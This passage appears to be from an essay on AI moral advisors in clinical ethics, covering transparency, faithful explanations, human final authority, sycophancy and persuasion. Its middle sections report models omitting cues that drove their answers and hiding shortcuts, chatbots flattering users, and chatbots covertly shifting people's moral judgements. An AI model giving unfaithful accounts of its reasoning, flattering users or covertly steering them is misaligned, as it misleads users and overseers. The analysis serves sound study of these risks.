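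Experiments can test how well machines function. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 language models with the actions they chose, and found that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that did not live up to them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable one of its own. A person who did this would have trouble standing behind their words. Developers might train a model to be more consistent, but Sparrow's objection would remain, because he holds that no output could show that a machine really feels remorse. His view is therefore protected from counterevidence, but a machine's mistakes can't confirm it either.

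Evidence matters more to whether people should defer. Enoch's argument depends on whether the advisor makes fewer mistakes than the user, and Sliwa's depends partly on whether informed people agree. Researchers could even test the abilities Hills describes. They could advise nurses on a case in which a patient refuses treatment and, a month later, ask them to explain the decision and judge a slightly different case without help. If the advised nurses did worse than nurses who had worked through the first case themselves, Hills's worry would have good support.

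Existing experiments mostly measure how much AI advice influences people. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had a language model defend its recommendations with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, although absurd ones may have put them off. This suggests that people can accept a recommendation without making much use of the reasons for it, which is what Hills fears. The experiment does not show how much they understood afterwards.

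Surveys of people's preferences are less informative. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that people preferred human advisors even when a machine gave identical advice, and that they worried about the machine's lack of human experience. So Sparrow's intuition is common, but it may not protect people much from AI's influence. In Wolff's experiments with nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice from AI and from humans influenced people's choices to a comparable degree.

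A hospital has to consider more than whether one nurse may defer. Byrnes and Robinson argue for a presumption against using AI for ethics consultation. A hospital could adopt one even if the advice were good, for example because staff might stop discussing hard cases with each other. It could also agree with Sparrow about authority and still provide a program that asks questions or finds relevant cases, just as it provides a library. It needs evidence of how using an advisor compares with what its staff would otherwise do. A trial could give an advisor to some wards but not others, and compare how often staff overlooked a patient's stated wishes, how often they called a colleague or an ethicist, and whether patients and families felt listened to. The results might well differ between a hospital with an ethicist on call and one where the night staff have nobody to ask.

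## Whether disclosure and stated reasons make the advice transparent

Almost everyone who would let a hospital use such a program wants its advice to be transparent. They mean at least four different things by "transparent", and a program can meet some of these demands but not others. Suppose a program recommends honouring the 17-year-old's refusal of his antiretrovirals.

| Demand | What would meet it in the boy's case |
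|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling him and his family that the advice came from a machine |
| Visible weights | Showing that his autonomy counted for more than his health |
| Justification | Explaining why his autonomy should count for more in this case |
| Faithful explanation | Giving the reasons that really produced the recommendation, as opposed to reasons composed afterwards |

The nurses can disclose in one sentence that they consulted a program, but the boy won't know unless they remember to tell him. The other demands are harder to meet, and old and new programs fail different ones. MYCIN printed the rules it had used but didn't justify them. A chatbot can justify almost anything, but the nurses can't easily tell whether its justification had any part in producing its answer.

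### Weights without reasons

Byrnes and Robinson argue that programs such as METHAD and MedEthEx can at best show their weights. Hospital staff would probably see only a recommendation. Even if the software also showed them how METHAD had weighted autonomy and beneficence, or which of MedEthEx's clauses had decided the case, they would learn that the boy's autonomy had outweighed the benefit to his health, but not why.

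According to Byrnes and Robinson, finding the right action in a hard case means finding out which of the conflicting duties is stronger. Explaining why an action is right therefore requires explaining why one duty outweighs another, and citing a weight only states that it does. They compare citing a weight to saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

The real nurses got a better explanation from the hospital's on-call ethicist. The ethicist agreed with them that staff may sometimes force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially if a single dose is enough. But this patient would need his drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and would benefit in the long term only if he cooperated. Forcing him would therefore achieve much less than it first seemed. The nurses could then tell his family and their colleagues what made his case different.

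The only available explanation for the weight METHAD gives autonomy is that an algorithm chose its weights to reproduce ethicists' verdicts. The Andersons' programs are a little more transparent, because a user can trace a rule back to the cases behind it. A nurse might find that the program recommends accepting the boy's refusal because ethicists had accepted a religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic. Judges argue from precedent in much the same way, but they also have to explain why two cases are alike. The program can't provide an explanation of why a teenager who has had enough of hospital routine resembles a man with a long-standing religious conviction.

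The contrast with people is less sharp than Byrnes and Robinson make it, because the ethicist's explanation is also limited. If the boy's mother asked why hundreds of forced doses are so much worse than one, the ethicist could describe what it would be like to hold him down every morning and evening, but could add little after that. Human justifications also end in judgements about weight, but they get further first because they give the family facts to check and a comparison to dispute.

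A program could partly do the same if its designers gave it an input for the number of forced doses. The nurses could change the entry to a single dose and run the case again to see whether the recommendation depended on the number of doses. They would still have to decide for themselves whether that number ought to matter.

### Human judgement is opaque too

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) had already defended METHAD's transparency in a short commentary, *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*. They observe that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where these came from or how much each factor contributed, so a program that displays its weights is fairly transparent by comparison.

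They think the program could also make an ethics committee more open, even when the committee rejects its advice. Suppose the program recommends honouring the boy's refusal and shows how much weight it gave to his health. If the committee thinks his health should count for more, its members have to work out why in order to defend that view, and they can then give that reason to the boy and his family. Without the program's figure, the members might never have identified what they disagreed with.

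This is a good argument for showing the weights, but it does not answer the objection, because the committee supplies the reason. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that AI cannot take part in the human process of justifying a decision to a patient. On their account, the weights are useful because they prompt people to justify their decisions.

People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which experimenters secretly altered the outcomes of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for those outcomes. The ethicist in the boy's case might have recoiled from the idea of holding him down and found the argument about doses afterwards. The nurses would then have received a justification that didn't faithfully explain how the ethicist reached the judgment, but it would have helped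 them just as much.

Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, reply that human decisions at least remain open to questioning. They write about diagnostic AI in British hospitals, where colleagues can ask a doctor to explain a decision and probe the explanation. If the doctor may have invented the explanation without knowing it, such questioning is a poor way to find out what caused the decision, though a much better way to find out whether the doctor can defend it.

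Questioning also commits people to their answers. If an ethicist tells the nurses that a single dose would be different, then objects to a single forced dose next month, the ethicist will have to explain the inconsistency. If a nurse starts a new conversation with a chatbot next month, it may give a different principle, and nobody will have to explain why.

### Chatbots that argue

A hospital could respond to the complaint about weights by letting a program like METHAD make the recommendation and then asking a chatbot to explain it. Byrnes and Robinson anticipate this proposal and answer it with a story about an obstetrician.

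The obstetrician's patient is early in a slow labour. He tells her that a caesarean would be best, but his real reason is that he wants to play golf before going home. He can't say that, so he searches Google for reasons why doctors prefer caesareans and gives her one. Other doctors may well act on that reason, but it doesn't explain why he recommended the operation. Similarly, the chatbot would describe why somebody might honour the boy's refusal, not why METHAD recommended doing so.

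The example shows that the chatbot's explanation might not be faithful, but an unfaithful explanation can still contain a good justification. Whether the patient needs a caesarean depends on her labour. If one of the reasons from Google applies to her, the operation may be right, and another doctor could confirm this without knowing about the golf. Similarly, if a chatbot tells the nurses that a single forced dose would be different from two a day for years, they can check the facts and consider whether the difference matters, and the argument is as good as it would be if the ethicist had made it.

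So chatbots can escape the objection about weights, at least when the people they advise can judge the argument. When those people can't, faithfulness matters. The obstetrician's patient has no medical training, and she accepts his reason mainly because she trusts that he based his recommendation on an examination of her case. If she knew about the golf, she would ask for another doctor. A tired nurse who accepts a chatbot's recommendation without following its argument trusts it in the same way.

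Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to find a bias or predict what the chatbot will recommend for the next patient. If the chatbot honoured refusals more readily when the patient was articulate, it might never give this as a reason. It would cite autonomy each time, and each explanation might look sound by itself.

Byrnes and Robinson discussed a pair of programs, one that makes recommendations and another that explains them without access to the first program's workings. A single chatbot that does both might give more faithful explanations, particularly if it writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many recent models do. Researchers have tested this, mostly outside ethics. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who found that hidden cues often influenced models' answers but were left out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues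 later found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly influenced their answers.

Training can make a model's stated reasons less complete. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. During that run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

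Explanations that omit something can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to related questions. In one moral dilemma with equal numbers of people on each side, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose not to intervene and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". If that was its real reason, it should also choose not to intervene in similar dilemmas.

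The explanations improved the predictions, but much less in ethics than elsewhere. The improvement score was 42.8% on a set of diabetes cases and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, the lowest of any dataset. A model sometimes gave different answers to the same question, which no explanation could have predicted, but this did not seem to account for most of the unfaithfulness.

Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that models changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices when they had to give a rationale first. This suggests that writing out reasons influences the choice. But a nurse who gets a recommendation without reasons, and then asks the question again with a request for them, may receive an explanation of a different answer.

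A system can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a toll booth case in which people and models all rejected an excuse involving a stolen car. Most of the people rejected it because it was irrelevant to the duty in question, but every model classed the case as morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. Someone who compared only the verdicts would have found perfect agreement. Yet the models might accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involved no crime.

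### Do people use the reasons?

The nurses might still be able to use a chatbot's reasons to decide whether to follow its advice, even if those reasons don't reflect how it produced the advice. But experiments suggest that many people make little use of the reasons they are given.

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl began studying this with an early version of ChatGPT. According to the research institute bidt, they found in a 2023 experiment that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice when they asked it the same moral question repeatedly. They then showed some of this advice to 767 participants before asking them to judge a dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge and into its path.

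Of the participants whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger, 63% thought it right to do so, compared with 25% of those it advised not to. When the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Yet 80% of participants said the advice had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. On a University of Southern Denmark page, one of the researchers adds that when the team asked people what they would have decided without any advice, their answers still differed according to the advice they had read.

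All the advice in that experiment came with an argument, so participants might have been responding to the argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 new participants. They used the footbridge dilemma again and varied three things, which made eight groups (a 2 × 2 × 2 design): whether the advice was for or against pushing the stranger, whether it came with an argument, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor.

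Whether ChatGPT gave an argument for its advice made no significant difference. With an argument, 70% of participants endorsed pushing after ChatGPT advised them to, and 27% after it advised them not to. Without one, the figures were 77% and 23%. Attributing the advice to a human moral advisor made no significant difference either. The figures for the human advisor, with an argument, were 75% and 18%.

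The published version of the study, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. On this reading, participants wanted someone to settle the question and didn't much mind who it was or what reasons they gave. The problem would then be as old as advice, and chatbots would make it worse mainly by being available at any hour on any subject.

This experiment tests people, so it provides little evidence about the quality of any chatbot's reasoning. The advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, and a current model could write a longer and better argument. The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who will have to hold the boy down may read more carefully than someone judging a hypothetical stranger on a bridge.

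Landes and colleagues also found that good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did. They used less exotic dilemmas and a live model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they presented as "AdviceAI". In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. The 663 participants gave an opinion, asked AdviceAI some questions of their own, and then read its recommendation to take the higher price. The sensible reasons included what the extra $100 could pay for, and the absurd ones included the possibility that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. When AdviceAI gave no reasons, it restated the situation at similar length.

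On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), the average judgement fell from 25.3 to 16.9 among people who got sensible reasons or none, while absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the altruistic end.

An earlier study in the same series tried to make people distrust AdviceAI before it gave its recommendation. A low-quality version told one participant to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version far worse than the good one, but when it gave them ordinary advice about the laptop or a used car, they followed it about as much as they followed the good version. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

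That may be true, but both teams tested reasons that participants could easily have supplied themselves. Anyone can work out that five deaths are worse than one, or that $300 is more than $200, so saying so adds very little to the recommendation. The ethicist's point about the single dose was useful because the nurses had not seen its significance. Neither experiment shows how people respond to a reason that is new to them, but both show that hospitals shouldn't assume that putting an argument on the screen will make staff think harder.

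### What disclosure changes

Disclosing that advice came from a machine did little to reduce its influence in the footbridge experiments. Landes and colleagues also had 189 people read GPT-4o's advice under the name of either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable, but they followed the advice about equally under either name.

The source mattered more in an experiment that let people compare two answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer the same dilemmas and gave it one of Appiah's replies as a style example, so that raters would not simply be choosing between writing styles. The *Times* published all twenty dilemmas after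 GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

In a pilot study, 100 laypeople, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and found the two sources about equally useful. Other participants saw both answers side by side and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and students 51.3%. The figures for experts and students do not differ significantly from an even split. Only eleven experts made this comparison, so it is weak evidence of what experts prefer.

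The main experiment divided 642 laypeople among three conditions:

| What participants saw | Share preferring the human advisor |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, with the sources hidden | 46.3% |

The large drop between the first two rows does not necessarily show that reading the advice overcame people's distrust of machines, because the question also changed, as Meincke and colleagues point out. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which of two answers was more useful. Someone could prefer GPT-4's answer and still want to hear from a person without contradicting themselves.

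The last two rows can be fairly compared because those participants answered the same question about the same text. Showing the sources raised the human's share by about seven points. The effect is modest and concerns which answer people rated as more useful, so it doesn't contradict the finding that labels barely affect whether people follow the advice they get.

On four of the twenty dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its answer. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether it is all right to move unattended gear on a beach. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. So readers may well notice what an answer contains when they see another beside it. A hospital could use this by showing its staff the best case for each side.

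Meincke and colleagues worry that early disclosure could put people off good advice. They suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before learning the source, although they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. The order hardly matters as long as people learn the source before they decide. Hiding it until afterwards would be wrong even if the advice were excellent, because some people agree with Sparrow that moral advice needs a person behind it, and they would be unable to act on that view.

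Leaving the source vague would also give the machine credit that belongs to people. *A moral Turing test* found that participants struggled to tell human moral justifications from AI ones and agreed more with those they believed to be human, regardless of who wrote them. A hospital that didn't name the source could therefore win more agreement from a family just because they assumed the advice came from a human ethicist. Avoiding that is worth a seven-point drop in enthusiasm.

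### Uses for an explanation that persuades nobody

Even if reasons don't make people more likely to follow advice, transparency can still be useful, for example by helping the staff justify their decision to others. The boy's parents may ask why the nurses have stopped giving him his drugs, and "the program recommended it" is a bad answer even if the recommendation was right. The nurses need reasons that they understand and accept. It doesn't matter here whether a chatbot composed those reasons after reaching its answer, as long as they are good and the nurses present them as their own, not as an account of how the chatbot works.

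Disclosure can also let people contest the advice. MedEthEx's recommendation about the boy would depend on whether a nurse had recorded his refusal as fully autonomous. If the hospital showed him that entry, he could say that he had thought for months about stopping the drugs and wasn't just worn out. He might not care how the program weighs autonomy against beneficence in general, but he would care that somebody had described him incorrectly. For cases with no agreed answer, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues similarly suggest that a program could show which weightings favour continuing treatment and which favour stopping it. Visible weights are more useful for contesting advice than Byrnes and Robinson imply, because people can dispute an entry or a weight without knowing why the program uses it.

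Explanations also help people investigate mistakes. Ibrahim and Hudson imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department feeling ill and slightly confused. A triage program rates her as low risk for sepsis, so a senior doctor doesn't see her promptly, and hours later she goes into septic shock. It turns out that her beta-blockers had kept down her heart rate, which the program relied on heavily. But the staff can't find out why the program discounted her confusion, and the company that sells it won't disclose how it works, so they can't tell her how it reached its recommendation.

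Ibrahim and Hudson think a meaningful explanation for such a patient would identify the main facts behind the output, give the reasoning in medical terms, and state how reliable the program is for patients like her. They don't expect hospitals to decipher a neural network for her. Moral advice could meet a version of their standard. The statement about reliability might be that ethicists disagree about mature minors who refuse treatment, or that the designers tested the program on very few such cases.

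An investigator, unlike the boy's parents, needs a faithful explanation, and a chatbot's own account is poor evidence of what influenced it. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that popular tools for estimating which inputs mattered most can also be unstable or misleading. It is safer to test the program's behaviour by changing one detail of the boy's case, such as his race or how fluently he explains himself, and running it many times to see whether the recommendation changes. This works even if nobody can read the program's weights, but the hospital must have recorded what the nurses entered and which version of the software they used.

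The experiments so far mostly measure whether people agree with advice, so they provide little evidence about any of these uses. A better study would give nurses and doctors realistic cases and a current chatbot, and randomly vary whether they saw a bare recommendation, the weights behind it or a full argument. Some of the recommendations would rest on a plausible mistake, such as a misread fact about the patient or a comparison with a case that differs in an important way, because absurd mistakes, such as those involving sentient laptops, are too easy to spot. The researchers could count how many mistakes the staff caught. They could then ask the staff to explain each decision to an actor playing the patient's mother, and have ethicists who didn't know which version the staff had seen judge the explanations. If the full arguments helped staff explain their decisions but made the mistakes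 harder to catch, hospitals would have to decide which matters more.

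## Whether a human with the last word still exercises judgement

Staff who spot a mistake in a program's advice also need the authority to reject it, so nearly every proposal leaves the decision to a person. This rule is easy to write into hospital policy, but it protects patients only if that person rejects bad advice. It also does little good if they reject sound advice they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

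### The authority dilemma

Byrnes and Robinson doubt that a hospital can get both results from a program. The hospital has to tell its staff whether they may ignore the program's recommendations, and both answers seem bad.

Suppose the program recommends honouring the 17-year-old's refusal of his antiretrovirals, and staff are free to ignore its advice. The nurses consulted it because they couldn't decide, and a bare recommendation hasn't helped them understand the case. Those who already leaned towards honouring his refusal will follow the advice, and the others probably won't. To decide whether to follow it, they still have to answer their original question, so they wasted their time entering his details.

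Now suppose the hospital treats the recommendations as orders, and the program recommends forcing the drugs on him twice a day. Its training cases may have included nobody like him, the software may have a bug, or a nurse may have mistyped something. The staff have to carry out the recommendation anyway. Such errors could also persist, because people who routinely follow a program are unlikely to notice when it is wrong. Ethicists could check its recommendations only by reviewing each case themselves, and the hospital bought the program to avoid paying for that work.

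Staff don't have to obey a human ethicist either, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that the same dilemma doesn't arise, because an ethicist gives reasons that anyone who rejects the advice is under pressure to answer. The ethicist can then correct a misunderstanding or raise a further point. Staff also have grounds to discount a program's verdict because it depends on what a nurse entered in a restrictive form, and she knows far more about the boy than the form can hold. With an ethicist, though, she can explain the boy's situation while the ethicist explains the moral considerations, and they can reach a decision together.

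This explains well why an ethicist is more useful than METHAD, but it is less convincing about chatbots. A nurse can describe the boy to a chatbot in as much detail as she likes, and it will respond to her objections for as long as she keeps raising them. An ethicist still has the advantage of being able to talk to the boy, while a chatbot has only the nurse's version of events. The nurse will also probably see the ethicist again, so she can't escape uncomfortable arguments as easily as she can by closing a chatbot.

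### When optional advice should change a decision

The claim that optional advice is useless has a more basic problem. People who know how reliable an advisor is can have good reason to follow a recommendation they disagree with, even if it comes without an explanation. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A clinician thinks there is a 55% chance that honouring a patient's refusal is right, and the only alternative is to override it. She consults an advisor known to be right in 80% of such cases, and it recommends overriding the refusal. If honouring it is right, the advisor has made a mistake, which had a 20% chance of happening. If overriding it is right, the advisor has given the correct answer, which had an 80% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

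P(honouring is right, given the advice) = (0.55 × 0.20) / (0.55 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80) = 0.11 / 0.47 ≈ 0.23

Her confidence falls from 55% to about 23%, so she should change her decision, although nobody has ordered her to. If the advisor had agreed with her, her confidence would have risen to about 83%.

More generally, she should reverse her decision when an advisor opposes it and the advisor's accuracy exceeds her confidence. If she had started out 95% confident, she would still be about 83% confident after the advisor opposed her, and should stick to her decision. Optional advice can therefore settle doubtful cases while leaving staff free to reject a recommendation that obviously results from a typing error. Byrnes and Robinson stress that staff consult the program when they are torn, but this is when advice should make the most difference.

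The calculation requires knowing the advisor's accuracy on cases like this one, which is much harder to establish for moral advice than for a blood test. An advisor with a good overall record might be right about teenagers only 55% of the time, and its disagreement would then leave the clinician with exactly a 50% chance of being right. The formula also assumes that the advisor's mistakes are independent of the clinician's. If both relied on the same misleading note in the patient's file, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

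Even when all these conditions hold, the advice gives the clinician no reason she could offer the patient's family, so Byrnes and Robinson's complaint about justification still applies.

### How people respond to advice they can ignore

Most people don't apply Bayes' rule to advice. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites Bonaccio and Dalal's finding that people typically incorporate only about 20% to 30% of other people's advice into their own judgements. Even that could be enough to change the clinician's decision in the illustration. Based on the advisor's verdict alone, the chance that honouring the refusal is right would be 20%. A clinician who started at 55% and moved a quarter of the way to 20% would end up at about 46%, just under half.

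People may give more weight to advice from AI. In a pathology test, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants moved about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure, when night staff might be most likely to consult a program. Moving halfway every time makes sense only if the AI's estimates are about as good as one's own.

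AI also influences moral judgements when people are free to ignore it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found this with the footbridge dilemma. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared this influence with group pressure in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. In 12 of these, some participants heard six actors, posing as fellow participants on a video call, give answers that most people would reject. Others heard these answers from what they thought was an AI, though it was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A control group answered alone.

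When the supposed AI gave a sentence or two of justification, it influenced people about as much as the unanimous group did. Without a justification, it influenced them less. In the video-call condition, 56% of the answers that participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons. So people often went along with the group just to fit in, but those who went along with the AI seem to have agreed with it.

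In the footbridge experiment, reasons made no difference. This may be because many people find either answer to the footbridge dilemma acceptable, whereas Venerina and colleagues had their AI defend unpopular answers, which people may not accept without a reason. But they had only about 40 people in each condition, so the difference could also be due to chance or to the unusual set-up.

Being able to consult an AI can change people's behaviour even if nobody pushes them to take its advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports studies in which participants could decline to answer. Without AI, they suspended judgement 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. When they could ask an AI for advice, they almost never suspended judgement. This matters in a hospital because "I don't know" is often the right response to a hard case, and it leads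 the nurses to call an ethicist or go back and ask the boy another question.

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, but an official has the last word and can confirm or change its assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may still be exercising judgement, since they may have nothing better to go on and the system does not show them its accuracy. But they disagree so rarely that they are unlikely to be catching many mistakes.

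These findings suggest that staff may treat optional advice as binding, whereas Byrnes and Robinson worried that it would change nothing. The hospital would then have the unchecked errors of a binding system, even though a person had officially made each decision.

### Advice that agrees with the user

If advice had no effect when it agreed with the user, a flattering chatbot would waste time but do no other harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such flattery affects people who have fallen out with someone. *Science* published the study in March 2026, with one more experiment than the team's 2025 preprint.

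They first measured how common the flattery was. Across 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiments on users don't depend on how common flattery is today.

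Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a sycophantic or a critical model. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the average ratings in the sycophantic condition differed from those in the critical one.

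| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants' belief that they were right still rose by about one point out of seven, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by half a point. When they wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

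Participants liked the sycophantic model more. In the live chat and the experiment on tone, they trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. A company that trains its chatbot to please users may therefore make it worse at giving moral advice.

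The main limitation of these experiments is that they compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The experiments also measured intentions, not whether participants later apologised.

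Still, the results show that agreement has an effect. In the earlier illustration, support from an advisor with 80% accuracy raised the clinician's confidence from 55% to 83%. If a chatbot agrees with whatever she suggests, its support is not evidence that she is right, and her confidence should stay at 55%. A clinician who doesn't realise this may stop looking for other options while believing she has had a second opinion.

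### Changes that last

These experiments measured people's judgements immediately after the advice, so its influence might have been temporary. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also measured judgements two weeks later in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight short scenarios were from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly.

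After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change their rating without telling them. It argued for leniency if they had rated the behaviour above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. In the other four, the control condition, it chatted about neutral topics such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

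The table shows the average ratings from the 26 people who experienced all three conditions and returned for the follow-up. Cohen's d is the size of a change measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Cohen's d just after | Cohen's d two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rating | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 2.27 |
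| More lenient rating | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | No significant change | No significant change |

The abstract gives the largest effect as 2.07 instead of 2.27. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over time, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements. The shift towards leniency was about half a point on a nine-point scale, which sounds larger when expressed in standard deviations.

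The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because there were so few participants, all of them young and from one university. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues found no such drift over the five minutes, so the immediate effect is probably real. But by the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen, which makes it harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed to any lasting change.

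The neutral chats don't show what would have happened if people had just thought about each scenario for five minutes. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that the manipulation went unnoticed. This evidence is indirect, and asking participants would have been better.

The researchers told the chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach", raise considerations through questions and comparisons, and end each turn with a question. From the outside, this looks very much like Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. So an assistant that only asks questions can still lead users to a conclusion its designers chose in advance.

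*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of lasting change, from larger preregistered experiments. In one, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o before judging it again. One version argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

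Half of the dilemmas involved a harmful act that produced a greater benefit, and half involved a similar act that did not. This allowed Lyu and colleagues to measure concern for consequences (U) separately from aversion to causing harm (D). In the standard version of this method, R₁ is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefit is small, and R₂ is the share they reject when it is large:

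U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

For example, someone who rejects 90% of the acts with a small benefit and 50% of those with a large one has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83.

Each version moved people towards the theory it argued for. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on aversion to harm and 0.98 on concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences shrank to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still significant. Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

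The other experiment had 274 American participants, including a group that had no chatbot. People who talked to the rule-based version became more averse to causing harm, and this was associated with less support for new policies on matters such as vaccination and abortion, which the chatbot had not been asked to argue about. The version that argued from consequences had no comparable effect on policy views.

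People may still have been exercising judgement, since changing one's mind in response to a good argument is part of it. But Lyu and colleagues assigned people at random to the two versions of the chatbot, which moved them in opposite directions on the same dilemmas. What they came to believe depended partly on which version they happened to get, even though all of them had the last word.

### Losing moral skill, or training it

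Even good advice might weaken people's judgement over time. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. People develop moral skill by noticing what matters in a situation and deciding what to do, so a technology that does this for them takes away their practice.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people might lose one narrow skill because they always delegate the same task first. For instance, nurses might let a program judge whether each patient's refusal is autonomous and make the rest of the decision themselves. This would be hard to prevent, because people have good reason to delegate whatever saves them the most effort. But they could use the time saved to develop other skills, such as talking to a frightened patient.

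There is little direct evidence for this worry. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. The closest experimental evidence comes from a simulated medical task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe their earlier finding that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they worked alone. These participants could do the task well without help, so the AI had made them worse at it. But they were sorting pictures of cells by colour, and they had picked up a bad habit rather than lost a skill through lack of practice.

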